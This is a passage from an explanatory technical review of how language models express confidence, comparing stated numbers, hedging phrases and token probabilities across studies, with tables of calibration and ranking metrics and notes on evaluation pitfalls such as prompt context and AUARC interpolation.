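The paper is best known for claiming that assistants' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. But many companies did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them using self-consistency over ten answers. These estimates provide little direct evidence about token confidence.

Stated numbers usually had a lower ECE than that baseline. GPT-4's single-guess number had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.078 and 0.445 for sampling. Sampling was sometimes better at ordering the answers. On TriviaQA, Claude 1's accuracy–coverage area was 0.915 with sampling and 0.839 with a stated number, and Llama-2's areas were 0.865 and 0.793. Some of that gap may come from better answers, since the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single one.

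Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, made a stronger case for sampling, using tasks that need more reasoning. They had GPT-3.5 work through each problem step by step, and compared the confidence it stated after one attempt with its self-consistency over five attempts. The average AUROC over five datasets was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.73 for self-consistency.

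A single reply to the Top-K prompt reached 0.65, and most of the remaining gap to self-consistency came from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On GSM8K, self-consistency reached 0.93 and Top-K only 0.59. Self-consistency works well on arithmetic because wrong calculations tend to end in different numbers. On the other four datasets, self-consistency averaged 0.68 and Top-K 0.67, so using five times as many replies gained almost nothing.

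The two signals can also be combined. One formula weights each sampled answer by its stated confidence:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

where $M$ is the number of samples, $c_i$ the confidence stated with answer $a_i$, and $\hat{a}$ the answer to be judged. Suppose three of five samples give the same answer with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other two give another answer with 0.6 and 0.8. The first answer gets 2.6 / 4.0 = 0.65, slightly more than the 0.6 it would get from counting.

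Xiong and colleagues also tried ignoring the stated numbers and using only the order in which the model listed its guesses. They estimated the probabilities that best fit the orderings across samples. For GPT-4, this reduced the average ECE over six datasets from 0.120 with plain counting to 0.069, but raised the AUROC only from 0.669 to 0.676.

The study tested two further prompts. In self-probing, the model answers in one chat and rates the answer in a fresh one, because people often spot other people's errors more easily than their own. In the multi-step prompt, the model rates each step of its working and the software multiplies the ratings, so five steps rated 0.95 give an overall confidence of 0.77. No prompt was best in every case. Self-probing gave the most consistent gains for GPT-4, and the Top-K prompt did best for GPT-3.5.

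### Overconfidence and round numbers

All the models that Xiong and colleagues tested in 2023 were overconfident when given the simplest prompt. They mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE over eight datasets was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. The AUROC improved much less, from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating how people write about confidence, though how a model computes the number may also be a cause.

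A model could have a low ECE and still have this problem. When GPT-4 worked through GSM8K step by step, it stated 100% confidence on every question and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its stated confidence was as useless for finding errors as Model A's.

Newer models still rely on a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on general knowledge, school mathematics and TruthfulQA questions as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

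| Model | Most common number | Its share of replies | Share of top three numbers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

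No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. The numbers they used most often were also too high. When Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100, it was right 79% of the time, and when GPT-5.2 stated 95, it was right 85% of the time.

Even so, these AUROCs are far above those from 2023, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. A model that states only a few different confidence values can evidently still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, if it gives the lower values to questions it is more likely to get wrong. The clustering matters more to someone who needs a fine cut-off. If the model states 100 in 68% of its replies, no threshold can select only the safest half.

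### The effect of the response scale

If models tend to state certain numbers, changing the scale may change how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measured this with metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of the actual separation to the separation possible given the model's performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means that no information is lost.

A scale from 0 to 20 did best for all six models and for Llama-3-8B, which the researchers added as a check. Compared with a 0–100 scale, it raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst. For GPT-5.2, the gain from the 0–20 scale stayed at 0.03 when the researchers reworded the prompt or raised the temperature.

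Raising the lower end of the scale to 20 made little difference, but every model did worse when it was raised to 60, with GPT-5.2's ratio falling to 0.69. The models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies fell clearly outside the range, and most of the numbers from every model were still multiples of five. Ending the scale at 97 instead of 100 lowered the ratio slightly for all six models.

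Part of these effects may come from the measure itself, which splits the numbers into high and low at 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On a 0–5 scale, only a 5 counts as high. On a scale from 60 to 100, a 95 is only 87.5% of the way up, so a model that keeps writing 95 drops into the low group. The 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the gain is small, and anyone who adopts it should check it with AUROC on their own questions.

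### Numbers or phrases

People rarely ask a chat assistant for a percentage and instead judge its confidence from wording such as "it's probably Paris." To compare such hedges with stated numbers, researchers need to convert the wording into a score.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers score 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, collecting 50,000 ratings in total. They trained a small language model to predict each sentence's average rating. The model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

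People agree less than those figures suggest, because the researchers dropped ratings far from the average and kept only 12,762. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps this spread by describing each phrase with a distribution of perceived confidence, and has a model rewrite answers using phrases that fit the intended level. However, its ratings come from a group of language models rather than people.

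Tao and colleagues tested hedging on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and finally with a request to state confidence as a number.

| Model | ECE: plain | ECE: told to hedge | ECE: number | AUROC: plain | AUROC: told to hedge | AUROC: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
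| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence was a good signal when given in phrases and useless when given in numbers. The reverse was true for GPT-5. So the 2023 finding that numbers do at least as well as phrases does not hold for every later model.

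The table is harder to interpret because the AUROC counts "I don't know" as a confidence of 0, while the ECE excludes it. A model that declines to answer the questions it would get wrong can therefore have a high AUROC even if its hedges are poor indicators of whether its answers are correct.

When models weren't asked to express their confidence, their hedges were usually a poor guide to whether they were right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on communicating risk, cites earlier findings that models hedge little and favour helpful, decisive answers. Training can help. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sentences whose hedging matched how much the model's sampled answers varied. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, this raised the AUROC of its unprompted wording from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the ECE stayed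 above 0.75.

### Wording that matches the model's own uncertainty

A hedge can also be judged by whether it matches the model's own uncertainty, whatever the right answer is. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this faithful calibration. A second model splits a reply into separate claims and rates how decisively each one is worded. The researchers then sample 20 more replies and check how far they support each claim. With $\mathrm{dec}$ for decisiveness and $\mathrm{conf}$ for that support, a reply with $N$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_N$ scores

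$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

In the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the first claim might have a decisiveness and a support of 1, and the second a decisiveness of 0.5 and a support of 0.9. The score would then be 1 − (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8, which is below 1 because the model hedged the birth year more than its samples justified.

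The overall score gives equal weight to every level of support, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten datasets. Even with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, no model averaged more than 0.62.

MetaFaith is a system prompt, written by another language model, that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. It raised the average score by up to 0.24 over a simple instruction to express uncertainty. Human judges preferred replies written with MetaFaith to those written with the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons.

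Much of the gain came without the part of the prompt about sensing uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues consider crucial. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure people and things, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, about 0.69 with the hedging part alone and 0.75 with the full prompt. The hedging part accounted for at least half of the improvement in all four models tested on PopQA.

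Faithfulness does not guarantee truth, because a repeated misconception counts as full support, as it does in self-consistency. A prompting method designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21, so the two aims can conflict.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently, so that a reader or a program could learn what it means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They gave each phrase a value equal to the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used the phrase. They measured confidence in a sentence as the share of sampled replies that did not contradict it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences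 of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8.

The values were fairly stable within one dataset. Predicting the confidence of a new sentence from its phrase gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the values came from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the value of "probably" in answers about one subject was a poor guide to its value in answers about another.

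Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but this depended heavily on counting the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own. When the researchers removed it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. A reader can therefore learn more from whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B hedge than from which hedge they use.

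Larger models tended to have lower errors, but not because their phrases were more distinct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets, 0.12, yet the values of its phrases within a dataset typically varied by only about 8% of their average. When every phrase corresponds to nearly the same confidence, the prediction is rarely far off, but readers learn very little from which phrase the model chose.

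### Frontier models in 2026

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests stated confidence in 15 more recent commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which predate GPT-6. The models answered each of 200 private multiple-choice questions three times, choosing one of four options and stating a probability from 0 to 100.

The questions fall into four groups of 50. One group requires spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another requires precise calculation, and a third requires recalling a particular word from a well-known book. The answers to the last group are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

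Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, even though several of them were reasonably accurate. Confident wrong answers raise the score a lot, so Model A scored 0.33 despite being right 60% of the time.

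The worst model was also one of Google's newest, so newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Size was a better guide, since the larger model of each generation had the lower Brier score in every family. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, gave numbers across the whole range, and it was more accurate when its numbers were higher. Nearly all the numbers from Flash-Lite, the worst, were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

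One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the volunteer was right on only 70.5% of the questions, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying the confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by 0.04. The volunteer's confidences were much more informative than Gemini's, although one volunteer is too few to say much about people in general.

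Refusals also affect the ranking. The researchers replaced each one with a random answer at 25% confidence, which on average scores the same as the random guesser. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models on the word-recall questions, often on copyright grounds, so scores on those questions partly reflect developers' copyright policies.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. They were underconfident, which is usually safer than being overconfident. The gap may also mean that some of the questions were easier to guess than their author intended.

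## Which is more reliable, the stated number or the token probability?

Studies disagree, partly because they compared different things. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better calibrated, but their baseline was agreement across ten samples, not actual token probabilities. Ni, Bi and colleagues used token probabilities in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) and found the opposite.

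The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and two versions of GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions taken from Google searches. The prompt asked for an answer of a few words, followed by "certain" or "uncertain". The token score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. To convert this score to "certain" or "uncertain", the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on 20% of the questions, then tested it on the rest.

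They also tested whether either signal gets worse on obscure questions. They asked the GPT-3.5 models 1,513 questions about who a celebrity's mother or father is ("Parent"), and 1,513 reversed questions that name the parent, who is much less famous, and ask for a child ("Child"). The table shows how often each verdict was right, meaning "certain" on a right answer or "uncertain" on a wrong one. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, is the score for giving the same verdict every time.

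| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated verdict | Token verdict | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Parent | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
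| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Child | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT, Parent | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT, Child | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The token verdict did better in every row, and by a wider margin on the less common questions. But the comparison favours it, because its threshold was fitted on questions with known answers, while the model's "certain" was used as given. On the Child questions, the fitted threshold marked 86% and 93% of the models' answers as uncertain. The models were nearly always wrong on these questions, so marking every answer as uncertain would have done almost as well.

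Ni and colleagues also report each signal's rank correlation with correctness, which doesn't require a threshold. By this measure, the token score was clearly better than the stated verdict on the common (Parent) questions and about equal on the obscure (Child) ones. For ChatGPT, the correlation on Parent questions was 0.58 for the token score and 0.18 for the stated verdict. On Child questions, the figures were 0.42 and 0.37 for ChatGPT, and 0.41 and 0.44 for GPT-3.5 Instruct. The comparison is rough because the stated verdict has only two values.

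Results on newer models are still mixed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both signals on the same answers from small open models. For Gemma-3-4B, which was right 16% of the time, the ECE was 0.50 for the token score and 0.78 for the stated number. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, confidence judged from a model's wording had better calibration and discrimination than either token probabilities or stated numbers.

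The two signals are also only weakly correlated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. One reason is that both scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale after a model has been trained as an assistant, which leaves little variation to correlate. That training also made the stated scores worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.29 against 0.19 for base models.

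### The same answer in three contexts

The same answer has a different token probability after every prompt, because a token's probability depends on the text before it. Most comparisons still treat an answer's token probability as a single number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters.

They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU (a broad exam), using Tian and colleagues' prompt for a short guess and a probability. They then measured each answer's token probability with different text before the answer. The answer, its stated number and whether it was marked right or wrong stayed the same.

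Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the model has answered "Paris" with a stated probability of 0.95. The three contexts are:

- The bare context. The prompt is "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", and "Paris" is the start of the model's reply.
- The "Answer:" slot. The prompt contains only the question. The reply already begins with "Answer:", and "Paris" comes next.
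- The "Guess:" slot. The prompt is the original one, with its instructions to keep the guess short and add a probability. The reply already begins with "Guess:", and "Paris" comes next, exactly where the model first wrote it.

"Paris" gets a low probability after the bare question because the reply could also start with "The capital of France is". The instructions in the third context rule out most other wordings, which raises the probability of "Paris". The table gives averages over the 20 settings, one for each pairing of a model with a dataset.

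| Context | Mean token score | Token AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

In the bare context, the token score is barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the stated number is clearly better. In the "Guess:" slot, the token score is better than the stated number. A researcher could honestly report either result from the same answers.

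The effect on calibration was just as large. The two signals' ECEs differed by 0.304 on average in the bare context, and moving to the "Guess:" slot changed that difference by 0.287 on average. The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 settings. The signal with the higher AUROC changed in 13, and in 8 of those the reversal was too large to attribute to chance.

### Why the ECE winner depends on accuracy

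ECE measures how far a score is from accuracy, so a change in accuracy can change which score has the lower ECE even if neither score changes. Suppose the token score is 0.15 on every answer and the stated number is always 0.85, which is roughly how the two compare in the bare context. Neither score can then distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, the token score has an ECE of 0.45 and the stated number has an ECE of 0.25. If the model is right 40% of the time, the two values swap and the token score has the lower ECE.

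In the "Guess:" slot, the token score and the stated number are both usually too high. If the token score is 0.73 and the stated number is 0.85, a drop in accuracy raises both expected calibration errors (ECEs) by the same amount, so the token score still has the lower ECE.

Kim and Kang saw this when they switched to a strict marking rule, which counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a listed answer after minor clean-up. Leaving out TruthfulQA, where almost no answer matches exactly, the switch lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. In the bare context, the difference between the two ECEs shifted in favour of the token score in all 15 remaining settings, by 0.181 on average. In the "Guess:" slot, the difference changed by only 0.005.

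AUROC does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so it does not have this problem. The context still changed the AUROC, so it must have changed how the answers ranked by token score.

### Which context is the right one?

The "Answer:" and "Guess:" prompts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang changed one into the other step by step. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" after the plain question raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.611. Adding an instruction to give only a short answer raised it to 0.719, the largest gain, and adding the rest of the answer template raised it to 0.759. Adding the request for a probability left it almost unchanged, at 0.757.

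The effect of each edit depends on the order of the edits. With "Answer:" kept in place until the end, the short-answer instruction alone accounted for 0.173, and it had the largest effect in either order. So readers would learn more from a prompt's full text than from whether it asks for confidence, which is what papers tend to mention.

The "Guess:" slot may have an unfair advantage because the model wrote its answers there. Kim and Kang tested this with a second set of answers, which the same models wrote when asked only for a short answer. For these, the token probability had an AUROC of 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. The stated number had an AUROC of 0.708.

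The advantage is therefore real, but it is fair if the aim is to judge a model's own answers. A system that has just generated an answer already has the token probabilities from the prompt it used, where they ranked answers better than the stated number did on average. Token confidence looks much worse in the bare context than it would be in practice. Kim and Kang recommend reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer, though they stress that no context is neutral.

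A threshold chosen in one context may not work in another. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 between two contexts, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject most answers in the first and accept most in the second. Rescaling fitted in one context also failed in the other. Isotonic regression fitted in the "Guess:" slot and applied in the bare context gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than a fit made in the bare context. In the opposite direction, the score was 0.149 worse.

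The effect did not shrink in larger models. In four models with up to 72 billion parameters, moving to the "Guess:" slot changed the AUROC by 0.20 to 0.30 on average. The change was smaller in base models, where the token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. With lettered options, the context changed the difference between the ECEs by less than 0.06 for four of the five main models, but by 0.15 and 0.34 for Qwen3.5-9B on its two tests. A letter can't be reworded, which probably explains most of the improvement.

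All of these answers were short and in English, and the models gave them without reasoning first. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or multi-turn conversations. They also marked answers by matching text, without human graders.

### What stated confidence responds to

Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang measured this by putting an answer of their choosing after "Guess:" and letting the model fill in the probability. The table compares the average stated confidence for two answers to the same question.

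| First answer | Second answer | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in its main form (TriviaQA) | Correct, as the first alias listed | +0.114 |
| Correct, in its main form (TriviaQA) | Another model's wrong answer | +0.074 |
| Correct, in its main form (all four datasets) | Another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Correct, in its main form | The model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

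On TriviaQA, rewording a correct answer changed the stated confidence more than replacing it with a wrong one. When the researchers used an alias (another accepted wording) as the correct answer, the models stated slightly more confidence in the wrong answers than in the correct ones. The main form of the answer matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time and the alias 18%, so familiar wording probably plays a part.

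*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a good confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, but change when the meaning does. Stated confidence did badly on both counts.

Across all four datasets, the correct answer got more confidence than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, far below the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers. The AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can do well by stating lower numbers on hard questions. That doesn't help within a pair, because both answers are to the same question. Stated confidence may be a better guide to which questions are hard than to which answers are wrong.

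However, the pairs were a hard test, because most came from questions the model could not answer. Its own accuracy on them was only 24%. The models could reject answers taken from unrelated questions, giving them an average stated confidence of 0.18, but they struggled with plausible mistakes.

The models also gave their own wrong answers about as much confidence as the correct ones. They weren't told who had written each answer, so they may simply have given high confidence to answers they were already likely to produce. Anyone who uses a model to check answers from another source should calibrate it on answers from that source.

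### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang also measured how much other choices change the difference between the two signals. The table gives the average change in the ECE and AUROC differences, depending on where they read the token score.

| Choice | ECE: bare context | ECE: "Guess:" slot | AUROC: bare context | AUROC: "Guess:" slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context or "Guess:" slot | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
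| Rule for marking answers right | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| How token probabilities are combined | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Formula for estimating ECE | up to 0.027 | up to 0.010 | – | – |

Researchers often worry about the bins used for ECE, but here the bins hardly mattered. The choice of context mattered most. Kim and Kang turned these results into a checklist for anyone who compares stated and token confidence:

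- Give the prompt and the decoding settings that produced the answer.
- Give the full prompt used to read the token score, including the chat formatting and where the answer starts.
- Say how the token probabilities were combined into one score.
- State the rule for marking answers right, and whether the questions had options.
- Report a ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE, and say how ECE was estimated.
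- Give an uncertainty interval for the difference, and name a winner only where the intervals support one.
- If the model rates a supplied answer, give its source and exact wording.

The checklist also includes confirming that the token score belongs to the model's own answer. Scoring the reference answer instead raised the token AUROC from 0.568 to 0.617 in the bare context and from 0.757 to 0.783 in the "Guess:" slot. These higher figures overstate how well the token score would perform in use, where there is no reference answer to score.

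Earlier papers often left out some of these details. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve comparisons, which used fifteen methods between them. For eleven of the fifteen, the papers made clear which text came before the scored answer. Nine methods had to combine several token probabilities, and the papers stated a rule for doing so for seven of them. Six methods took the probability-based signal from a prompt that asked for confidence, and nine took it from a prompt that did not. Ni and colleagues used the first kind of prompt and Tian and colleagues the second, so their results would be hard to compare even if they had used the same models and questions. The twelve comparisons were not a random sample, so they can't show how common these gaps are.

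### Beyond English

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared the two signals in 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of 500 professionally translated multiple-choice exam questions. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered under two prompts. One prompt asked for a letter, and the probability of that letter served as the token score. The other asked for a letter and a confidence percentage. The table covers the replies that software could read under both prompts.

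| Language | Accuracy | Stated ECE | Token ECE | Stated AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.71 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| African languages | 0.36 | 0.561 | 0.429 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In English, the two signals were equally badly calibrated, but the token score was much better at ranking answers. In the African languages, the stated number was clearly worse calibrated than the token score. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, average confidence can be estimated by adding ECE to accuracy. On that estimate, the stated number averaged about 0.94 in English and 0.93 in the African languages, even though accuracy fell by half. The token score fell from about 0.94 to 0.79, which was still far too high.

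The models chose different letters under the two prompts on 27% of the African questions, so differences in the answers could explain some of the gap. But when Grimbly kept only the questions with matching answers, the stated ECE was still 0.105 higher. The gap ranged from zero for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The gap also varied with the task. On AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the stated ECE was only 0.009 higher, and on matching answers it was 0.021 lower, so language alone can't explain the result on AfriMMLU. Software also could not read about 9% of the stated replies in the African languages, so their confidence is unknown.

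Token scores were the better signal, but still a weak one. Suppose a model answers the questions it is most confident about, passes the rest to a person, and must keep its error rate no higher than in English. Using token scores, it could answer only 7.6% of the African questions on AfriMMLU. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised that to 51%. Platt scaling cut the token ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't change the share of questions the model could answer, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

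### A flaw in how studies score round numbers

Models tend to state a few round numbers, which can distort a common way of comparing confidence signals. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

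The measure is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, or AUARC. The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects the least confident ones first. By convention, it ends at an accuracy of 1 when the user has rejected every answer. A confidence score with few distinct values gives only a few points on the curve, so the area depends on how the software interpolates between them.

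Linear interpolation joins the points on the curve with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next point. Model A gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and got six right, so its curve has two points, an accuracy of 0.6 with nothing rejected and 1 with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.80. Model B gave 0.8 to five answers (four right) and 0.4 to the other five (two right). Linear interpolation also gives it an area of 0.80, even though its confidence scores are informative and Model A's are useless. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.60 for Model A and 0.70 for Model B.

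Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the published code of several research groups. A likely cause is that scikit-learn, a popular software library, has no function for AUARC, so people use its general area function, which interpolates linearly. The table shows the effect for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four sets of classification tasks: film reviews with two labels, film reviews with five labels, question topics, and the relevance of products to a search. Cost is relative to predicting the label alone.

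| Confidence score | AUARC: linear | AUARC: stepwise | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Top-2 prompt | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Stated number, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
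| Stated number, digits weighted | – | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Agreement falls from first place to last among the five standard methods. The stated number beats the token probability under linear interpolation but loses to it under stepwise interpolation, so their ranking depends on an easily overlooked choice in the software.

Stepwise interpolation is fairer but slightly too strict in the middle of the curve, because a user can reject a random subset of the answers that share a value. On SST-2, Qwen3-32B reached 97.9% accuracy with 23.6% of its answers rejected, and 98.7% at the next threshold, with 39.7% rejected. Based on these figures, rejecting a random sixth of the tied answers in between should bring accuracy to 98% with about 26% rejected.

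### Weighting the digits

The last row of the table is a hybrid of the two signals. When a model writes "95", it also computes probabilities for the digits it could have written instead, and the written number discards them. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to compute an average:

$$C = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,(10\,t_d + u_d)$$

Here $t_d$ is the model's probability for digit $d$ in the tens place, $u_d$ is its probability for $d$ in the units place, and $C$ is a percentage. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to 9 and 0.3 to 8 in the tens place, and 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 0 in the units place. The tens place contributes 87 and the units place 4, so the confidence is 91% rather than the stated 95%. Another answer with a stated confidence of 95% might come out at 94%, so the two answers would no longer tie.

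The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit apply only after the tens digit the model wrote, and they might differ after a different tens digit. The error is small because the units digit can change the result by at most 9 points. The method also assumes that each digit is its own token, which isn't true of every model.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simpler version for models that state confidence as a decimal. It reads the probability of each possible first digit after "0." and treats each digit as the midpoint of its range, so an 8 counts as 0.85.

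For Qwen3-32B, weighting raised the number of distinct values from 8–12 to 630–2,227, depending on the dataset, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed. The Top-2 prompt did better on both. On SST-2, reaching 98% accuracy with the weighted score required rejecting 28.1% of answers, no better than the 26% expected from breaking ties at random.

The hybrid's main advantage is its efficiency. It had the best stepwise AUARC in the table but took only as much computation as asking for a single stated number, about a quarter of what averaging four samples takes. It needs log-probabilities, though, so it doesn't work with models that provide only text.

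Reasoning before answering changed how the original signals compared for Qwen3-32B. The AUROC of the label's probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance, while that of the stated number stayed at 0.66. This fits what Ma and colleagues found for final answers in mathematics. When a model answers directly, the token probability can be more reliable than the stated number if it is read in the prompt that produced the answer. After a chain of reasoning, the stated number is more reliable than the probability of the final answer alone.

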